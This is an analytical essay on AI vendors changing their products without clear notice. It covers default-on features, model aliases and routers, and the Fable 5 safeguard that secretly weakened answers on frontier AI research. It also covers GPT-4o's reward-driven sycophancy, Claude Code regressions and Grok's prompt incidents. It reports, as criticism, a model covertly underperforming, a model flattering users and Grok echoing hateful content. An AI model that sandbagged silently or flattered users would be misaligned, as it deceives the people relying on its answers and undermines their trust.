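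Microsoft admits that neither its two emails to subscribers nor its first blog post mentioned the Classic plan, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks. The company argues that continual innovation is the essence of a software subscription, so Copilot was part of what subscribers were already buying. It describes Classic as a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave, and as inferior because it would not receive further AI updates. Microsoft also notes that the emails pointed to pages where subscribers could manage or cancel their plans, and that it mentioned Classic publicly in January 2025.

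Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain, because a court will look at the overall impression the messages gave an ordinary customer. The firm's reasoning is persuasive. Subscriptions change over time, which may explain why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why a message about the customer's choices left out the cheapest one. Letting subscribers disable Copilot did not solve the problem either, because they could turn it off and still be paying for it.

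After the ACCC sued, Microsoft told customers they could stay on their plan or switch to Classic and receive a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. As of July 2026, Microsoft had filed its defence and the court had not yet ruled.

Two European regulators have begun investigating the same price change. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced its investigation on 26 June, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened one on 27 July. British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). The CMA has made no finding and plans its next update by the end of 2026, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026).

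The plaintiffs in a US lawsuit filed in November 2025 allege that around 10 October Google turned on Gemini, its AI system, for all users of Gmail, Chat and Meet, who previously had to opt in. They say the change let Google track private communications without permission (*Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After 'Secretly' Turning On Gemini AI*). Google denies wrongdoing and asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*).

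Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit on 7 July but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), she found that they had described what Gemini could do with users' data but had not alleged that it affected their own. Wise also ruled that the plaintiffs could not obtain an order against future harm, partly because they could prevent it "by disabling the feature they say puts them at risk", a passage quoted by Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases.

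The ruling was about standing, or whether the plaintiffs had suffered the kind of harm that lets a federal court hear their case. It did not decide whether Google needed permission. It did show a practical difficulty in challenging an unnoticed deployment. A user has to allege a specific harm before a court will consider the claim, but Google is far better placed than the user to know which messages Gemini processed. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had filed an amended complaint. They now say that Google turned the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in.

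### Does a default-on feature violate consent?

The moral objection to default-on AI does not depend on these cases. It can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A vendor needs a person's permission to use her device or data for a new purpose.
2. Permission requires a choice that she makes beforehand, knowing what she is agreeing to.
3. Leaving a setting alone is not such a choice.
4. Her earlier agreement to the vendor's terms, or to automatic updates, does not cover the new purpose.

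If all four are true, a vendor that turns on a new AI feature without asking does so without permission, however useful the feature is. Hanff makes a legal version of this argument about Chrome, citing the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. No court had tested his claim when Malwarebytes wrote about it.

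The first premise is too broad. While Chrome was unpacking Gemini Nano on Hanff's Mac, it also unpacked a list of revoked security certificates, which helps the browser reject websites it should no longer trust. Hardly anyone would want to approve each new version of that list. The premise is more plausible if it covers only purposes that a user would not reasonably expect of the product. People will then disagree about which expectations are reasonable, and Microsoft tries to widen those expectations by claiming that subscribers buy continual innovation.

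The second premise is harder to reject when a feature sends private material to another company, because users cannot get the material back by opting out later.

Research on defaults supports the third premise. If many people have a feature only because the vendor turned it on, their leaving it on is poor evidence that they agreed to it. Vendors can fairly answer that leaving a feature off is also poor evidence of refusal, since the user may never have heard of it. But the two settings still differ morally, because a user who has said nothing has not given permission.

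The fourth premise is strong when a customer has only agreed to a set of terms, because few shoppers open a licence agreement. It is weaker when the customer chose the service because it adds new features every month.

The vendors' best argument for switching features on by default is that many people never open their settings. If every new feature were off at first, only enthusiasts would benefit from most of them. This matters most for protective features such as Chrome's scam detection, which can't warn anyone while it is off. The people most likely to fall for a scam may also be the least likely to look for the setting. Asking everyone about each feature has a drawback too, because people who are asked constantly learn to click through the questions. Anyone who objects to a feature can also switch it off.

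This is a good argument for leaving scam detection on, but it does not extend to a writing assistant just because both use the same model. A vendor could install Gemini Nano for scam detection and wait until a user first clicks "Help me write" to ask whether to turn on the writing assistant. Users would then face the choice when they had a reason to think about it, and most people would never have to make it.

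The off switch is a weaker defence. Vendors who argue that most people never open their settings cannot also rely heavily on the switch, because most people would never find it. Consumer Reports found no way to turn off Google's AI summaries in search entirely, or Meta's AI across its apps, though Samsung puts the most important controls for its AI features on one page. A switch is also less useful if the next update turns the feature back on, as happened on some iPhones.

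The permission a vendor needs should depend on what the vendor is doing. Installing a model may require only clear notice and a way to remove it permanently, provided that the download does not cost the user money. Activating a model on the device calls for more care if it changes what people read or write, but they can usually undo that. There is a strong case for asking users before sending their private material to a new company, and letting them turn the feature off later is not a substitute.

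In an organisation, the people affected by an AI feature are usually not the ones who give permission for it. Under Microsoft's July notice, an administrator who did not respond within 15 days was treated as accepting on behalf of every employee, and of clients whose letters and contracts employees might paste into Copilot. The European Parliament's technical staff also decided for everyone when they switched features off, including for members who may have liked their writing assistants. Those members can notice that a feature is gone and ask for it back, but a client may never find out that their contract was sent to another company.

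## When the model behind a name is swapped

A vendor can replace the model behind a familiar name without changing anything on the screen, whereas a new button in Word gives an attentive user something to notice. Vendors and users can also disagree about whether the model was replaced, because "the same model" has at least three meanings.

### Three standards of sameness

The simplest standard is that two systems have identical weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. Replicate, one of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, labels each version of a model with a hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return months later to the version she tested. However, she still has to trust Replicate to run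 the version she selects.

A stricter standard for users is that systems A and B have identical output distributions. A language model gives each possible reply y to a prompt x a probability, P(y | x), and the standard requires P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x) for every prompt and reply. The two systems can still answer differently on a particular occasion, just as two fair dice can show different numbers. Outsiders can test for equality statistically on a sample of prompts, since nobody can test every prompt.

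The third standard is equal fitness for a given use. A law firm might require that a system summarise 98 per cent of contracts without a serious error, answer within a minute and send no documents to other companies. Two systems are equally fit for the firm's work if they meet these requirements equally well, within a margin the firm chose beforehand. One of them may still be useless to a customer with other requirements.

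Two systems with identical weights can give different outputs, because prompts, filters and settings also shape the answer. Systems with different weights can also give the same outputs. For example, swapping the positions of two artificial neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the file's hash but not the function it computes, apart from tiny rounding differences. Even when the outputs match, one system may be less suitable because it is slower or sends the law firm's contracts to a company the firm has never heard of.

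A compressed, or quantised, copy fails the weights standard. It also fails the output standard, because at least some probabilities shift, even where the most likely reply stays the same. It may still sort customers' emails into five folders just as well, and be cheaper. It may be less suitable for other work, since compression can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score. The model's name often doesn't reveal the compression. Together AI states that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq, another host, offers the same model without stating its precision. A customer who tests the model at one host therefore can't assume that the other runs an identical copy.

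A new system prompt changes a model's outputs without changing its weights. Suppose a vendor tells its chatbot to keep every answer under 100 words. Someone who uses it to draft reports can no longer do so, though someone who asks it for capital cities will hardly notice.

A retrained model with the same benchmark scores as its predecessor has different weights and almost certainly different outputs, so it may not be equally fit for a deployer's use. As with compression, the total score can stay the same even when many individual answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A benchmark may also not test something the deployer depends on, such as dates always appearing in the same format.

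The output standard is too strict for everyday use, since one extra comma in a system prompt could breach it. Weights are useful for keeping records, because a tester has to know which file she tested. But before a deployer relies on a changed system, she needs to know whether it is fit for her work, and the vendor can't certify that without knowing what her work is. A vendor that says "the same model" should therefore say what has stayed the same.

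### Ten releases behind deepseek-chat

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the API name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind the name in nineteen months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it kept both `deepseek-chat` and an older name, `deepseek-coder`, so that customers' programs would keep working, and pointed both at the new model.

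A deployer could therefore have used a long series of models without changing any code. DeepSeek recorded the updates in its release notes, so they were not silent, but a deployer who didn't read the notes had no other obvious sign of them. Many customers probably benefited from the newer models, but the same upgrades could have hurt a customer whose program relied on a particular behavior of an older model.

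Aliases like this are common. Google discloses that its cloud service's auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. Groq goes a little further with Llama, Meta's family of open models, by automatically moving requests for older versions to newer ones. A customer who asks for an older Llama may get a model she did not choose.

### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI changed the model for far more people at once on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed several older models from the menu. This was one of the most publicised launches of the year, not a silent update, but some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o opened the app to find it gone. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Developers could still request the older models through the API.

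The name GPT-5 also covered more than one model. As Abraham and Bucknall note, OpenAI discusses `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking` separately in its safety documentation. `gpt-5-main` answers quickly, while `gpt-5-thinking` reasons before it answers. In ChatGPT, a router chose between them based on factors such as how hard the request seemed and whether the user had asked the model to think hard.

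The quality of such a system depends on the router as well as the models. Suppose the reasoning model gets 95 per cent of tax questions right and the quick one 80 per cent. If the router sends 60 per cent of these questions to the reasoning model, chosen without regard to difficulty, the system gets 89 per cent right (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80). If a fault then sends every question to the quick model, the figure falls to 80 per cent, although neither model's weights have changed. OpenAI had a fault of this kind when it launched GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the automatic switch had been out of action for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

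Routing also makes it hard for users to compare results, because two people who type the same question under the same model name may get answers from different models.

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon also use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Late in the month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed a change in the manner of some replies. OpenAI then explained that it was testing a router that could switch models for a single message.

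There is a good case for the switch itself, because a person in crisis needs a careful reply more than a consistent one, and OpenAI considered its reasoning models better at following safety guidance. But a router can also switch models when nobody is in crisis. Someone writing a sad short story may have picked GPT-4o for its style and would find the more careful model worse for that purpose.

Naming the new model only if the user asks, as ChatGPT did, is harder to defend. OpenAI had published its plan, but a user could learn of a particular switch only if she already suspected it, and a person in distress is perhaps the least likely to ask which model is replying. She might, however, take an automatic label as a sign that the software had flagged her message as abnormal. A small, neutral label would reduce that risk and also show the short-story writer why the style had changed.

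### Kimi, Claude and Composer 2

A vendor could also pass requests to another company's model. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, had forwarded customers' requests to Claude and shown Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. It also alleged that Moonshot saved some of the exchanges to train its own models.

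Anthropic similarly alleged that DeepSeek identified people who reached DeepSeek's models through certain programming tools, including Claude Code, and relayed selected users' requests to Opus. If so, someone testing DeepSeek on its own chat page could easily have missed the substitution.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies over user data that may have reached Anthropic, The Information reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. As of 22 September, neither company had commented publicly and the regulator had not decided on any penalty, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

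The substitution therefore remains an allegation by a competitor. Anthropic is well placed to know what requests reached its own computers, but its records are weaker evidence of what Kimi's customers saw. Anthropic is also inconsistent about whether those customers knew. It writes that Moonshot forwarded requests "silently" and that one engineer "had no way of knowing", but also that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. The Chinese investigation may not settle whose model wrote the answers, because it appears to be mainly about where the data went.

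If the allegation is true, some customers may have received better answers than Kimi would have given them, but that would not have made the service fit for their use. The engineer, who was building a system for a large state-owned company, had reportedly given Kimi internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. Even if the replies had been identical to Kimi's, the swap would have exposed these secrets to an American company. As 林 points out, anyone who judged Kimi by such answers would also have been judging Claude.

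In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, did something like the reverse by putting a new name on a model built from another company's. It introduced Composer 2 as its own model, but a user soon found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot publishes. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further, and conceded that it should have said so at launch.

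Composer 2 is a different model from Kimi K2.5 under the weights standard because further training changed the weights, and Cursor could fairly give it its own name. But a model can inherit faults from the one it was built on. A customer who had found a weakness in Kimi K2.5, or whose employer restricts Chinese models, had good reason to want to know where Composer 2 came from. Comparing weights or outputs would not show this directly, so a deployer who cares about a model's origin needs to include it in her requirements and ask the vendor.

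### One set of weights, two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, so comparing them is a good test of how much identical weights guarantee about a model's behavior.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with 80.3 and 80 per cent. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, where Anthropic reported 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 per cent by itself, so Fable 5's result was closer to that of Opus 4.8 than to that of Mythos 5, whose weights it shares.

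If Opus 4.8 had scored its usual average on the tasks it took over, Fable 5 would have reached about 86.9 per cent. The shortfall may be due to chance. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than the rest, or switching models mid-task may have lowered performance.

Anthropic's early data showed that these safeguards triggered no fallback in more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Somebody who used Fable 5 to summarise contracts was in effect using Mythos 5, while a security specialist was often using Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. In September, Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model.

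### The visible and hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When one of these flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard for another subject.

The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively than it could, without telling the user. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model".

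Some news reports confused the two. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, said that Fable 5 would quietly reroute requests to a lesser model. Rerouting was part of the visible safeguards. Under the hidden safeguard, the model named on the screen did answer, but its help was weaker than usual. Anthropic later described the method in general terms as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", that is, changing what the model could do while it was running. Some early prototypes had caused the model to show repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress, but Anthropic says that the version it launched did not increase such signs.

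Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, and all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30 per cent of those organisations' requests. They probably send many more requests than most customers, which would make the true share lower, but it could still be far above 0.03 per cent.

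A researcher who had found the relevant paragraph in the 319-page system card knew that Fable 5 might weaken some of its answers, but she couldn't tell which ones. To decide what to do with a particular answer, she would have needed to be told each time the policy applied, not just that it existed.

Anthropic gave in to the researchers' protests the day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The model was still called Fable 5 after the change. Anthropic also revised the system card on 11 June and noted the revision in its changelog.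 The card no longer contains the sentence about invisibility, so readers who want the original wording have to find an older copy or a quotation.

### Was there a good reason to hide it?

Whether Anthropic should have restricted this work is a separate question from whether it should have hidden the restriction. Anthropic said it restricted the work because it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. It added that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

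Some critics rejected the restriction itself. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable "fully legitimate", even if they were partly competitive, but considered the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake.

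Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden mostly for practical reasons. When a safeguard is visible, a user can see each time a classifier catches her request and reword it until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

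This advantage is real, because probing is a serious problem for anyone who designs such filters, but it was smaller than it looks because Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed. A rival laboratory that had read the system card would have had the money and the motive to run Fable 5's code, measure the results and compare them with another model's. A doctoral student with a similar question would probably have trusted the answer. The secrecy would have delayed the well-funded developers Anthropic was worried about, but misled ordinary researchers more reliably.

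Keeping the safeguard hidden would also have made its mistakes harder to find. Anthropic could have examined samples of flagged requests and estimated how many were harmless, but people who were wrongly flagged could not have complained, because they would not have known. Suppose a researcher sends Fable 5 a thousand requests. The safeguard weakens ten of the answers, and another hundred are poor for ordinary reasons. She cannot tell which of the 110 poor answers the safeguard weakened. She may abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. If she is measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research, she may publish a result that partly measures the safeguard.

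With the hidden safeguard, Anthropic deliberately produced poor answers on a subject that some users knew well and cared about. A defender could reply that users never know for certain which answers to trust, since language models make mistakes without warning, and far more often than three times in 10,000. But users can learn from experience where a model tends to make such mistakes, and they can reasonably assume that its vendor is trying to reduce them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own professional field. He later praised Anthropic's quick reversal but did not think it fully repaired the trust that the company had broken.

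Anthropic could have withheld help without hiding that it was doing so. When a bank's fraud filter blocks a payment, the bank may not tell the customer which rule she triggered, but it does tell her that the payment failed, so she can call the bank or pay another way. A visible fallback similarly lets the researcher take her question to another model.

This openness comes with a less precise filter, at least for a time. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so some researchers with harmless questions would get Opus 4.8 when the hidden safeguard might not have affected them. But they would know about the switch and could complain to Anthropic.

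## Changes whose effects the vendor did not notice

Anthropic knew what Fable 5's hidden safeguard did, but vendors also change systems without knowing the full effect, so they can't disclose it accurately even if they want to. In August 2024 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, and admitted in its release notes that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. Eight months later it released another update to the same model and learned about the update's effects from the public.

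### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI produced the flattering version of GPT-4o through its ordinary update process. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments to the training separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

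The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

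A small change in how training signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 9 to 8.2. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 8.4 to 8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

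OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in this trial preferred the answers from a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily. But flattery raises approval, so a trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model that has just been trained to win it.

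Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. In both accounts, a few people at OpenAI noticed something that its measurements had missed. The company had to choose between their impressions and the figures. It launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

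The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and it spread this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the change because it expected "a fairly subtle update", but Altman announced it on X, and OpenAI's release notes for 25 April named GPT-4o. In the notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Readers could not have learned from the notes that ChatGPT would praise bad ideas. OpenAI could not have warned them properly unless it had taken its testers' unease more seriously.

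The rollback did not remove the fault entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users who had noticed the sudden change could reasonably think the problem was over, while a milder form of the same behaviour stayed in the default model.

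### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its other tests and trials, and check more thoroughly whether models followed its published principles of behaviour. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations.

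The promises about communication are the easiest for outsiders to check, and OpenAI's release notes show a mixed record. The notes do include some small changes that a vendor might once have left out. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI announced a change to GPT-4o's system prompt that only helped the model call the image generator at the right moment. In March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

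But in early June 2025, about a month after the promise, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The release notes record the withdrawal but not the deployment. The withdrawal entry is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags and OpenAI acted within days.

OpenAI took longer to notice a mistake it made in January 2026. When it lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking, it unintentionally lowered the Extended setting too. It restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and disclosed the error in an entry dated the same day. Until then, people who had chosen Extended to make the model think longer got less thinking than the setting had given them before.

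For a while, OpenAI kept its promise to explain limitations. Its June 2025 notes on a voice update and on o3-pro both have a limitations section, and in the voice note OpenAI warned of odd variations in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements. The 2026 notes for small updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant have no such section.

The promises about testing are harder to judge because OpenAI makes its launch decisions in private. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the incident the company saw an urgent need for sycophancy tests and had to speed up work on them. They also report that GPT-5, released that August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. This is evidence that the model improved, and it is consistent with the promise to test for sycophancy, but it does not show whether such a test has ever stopped a launch.

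### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights or affected the API.

Anthropic made the first change knowingly. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits for most tasks. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back to high effort. Anthropic had misjudged what its users preferred, and it restored the higher default on 7 April. Critics could still fairly say that Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally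 degrades its models is hard to reconcile with its choice of a default that had scored lower in its own tests.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also stores the processed text of a conversation for a time to make repeated requests cheaper, but has to process it again if the user is away too long. To make that restart faster and cheaper, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

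Instead, the program cleared old reasoning at every later turn of that session. Claude kept working but gradually lost its record of why it was doing what it did, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also altered the stored text, so Anthropic had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

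On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

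These changes looked like random variation because they reached different people at different times. A programmer who kept the default effort and left her session open over a long lunch each day would have found Claude less thorough from 4 March, and also forgetful in the afternoons from 26 March. From 10 April she would have noticed no problems until the answers became curt on 16 April. A colleague who had chosen high effort himself and started a new session after lunch would have noticed nothing until 16 April. If both had complained, their reports would have differed in both date and symptom. Users also complain when nothing has changed, and Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

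Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the program's session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms she described fit the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her report. Other users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses, which implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic had checked the API and found no fault in it, but these users were using Claude Code, which is built on top of the API.

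### Faults in the machines that run Claude

A vendor can degrade its service without changing the model, the prompt or any setting a user would recognise. Anthropic did this in August 2025 through three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how, from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were sent to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent were misrouted. Once a request was misrouted, the user's next messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Google's cloud service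 the fault affected fewer than four requests in a million.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault was in the step that picks out the most probable fragments of text before one is sampled. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this step, and it sometimes dropped the most probable fragment. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it believed it had already fixed the cause. The fault then came and went depending on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were on.

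Users speculated that Anthropic was saving computing power or had secretly swapped models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and its detailed account of the faults makes the denial credible. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had produced worse output, which was a fair description of most of August but not of the days when the problem peaked.

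### xAI and the Grok prompts

The Grok incidents of 2025 fit this category less well because at least one of the changes was deliberate. According to the xAI statement that IT-Online quoted, an unauthorised prompt change on 14 May directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. Whoever edited the prompt presumably knew what the new text was for, but if xAI's account is true, the people responsible for Grok did not. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

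In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI described the cause as an accident. It said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that an update late on 7 July to code that feeds into Grok had brought back outdated instructions. These told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. For the 16 hours the update was live, Grok therefore tended to echo whatever hatred it found in a thread.

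This may not have been the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier, xAI had deliberately added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI says it found the responsible lines by experiment, but the line it had deliberately added gives a similar instruction to one of those it blamed. The incident also shows a limit of publishing prompts, because if outdated instructions can enter through other code, Grok may be following a different prompt from the published one.

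### Why the vendors' checks failed

Changes can interact, and a vendor cannot test every combination. Ten adjustments to a model make 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all. Older changes can also interact with new ones, as the removal of the December workaround showed. But interactions explain how some faults arose better than they explain why vendors missed them. OpenAI tested the combined version of GPT-4o and would probably have noticed the flattery if it had measured it.

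Tests usually cover only the faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of one that nobody had. After the sycophancy incident, the company had promised users a choice of personalities, and one it introduced was "Nerdy". While training it, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and no test failed because none checked for it.

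The habit was still growing when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then found that the habit had also spread to answers without that personality. Answers written by the model had become examples for later training, so a quirk that OpenAI had rewarded in one setting could return in others. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, and it had to add an instruction against goblins to its programming tool. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way.

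A test can also measure the right quality too coarsely. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished work may miss the mistake, while a user who is watching Claude work and paying for the extra steps will notice it.

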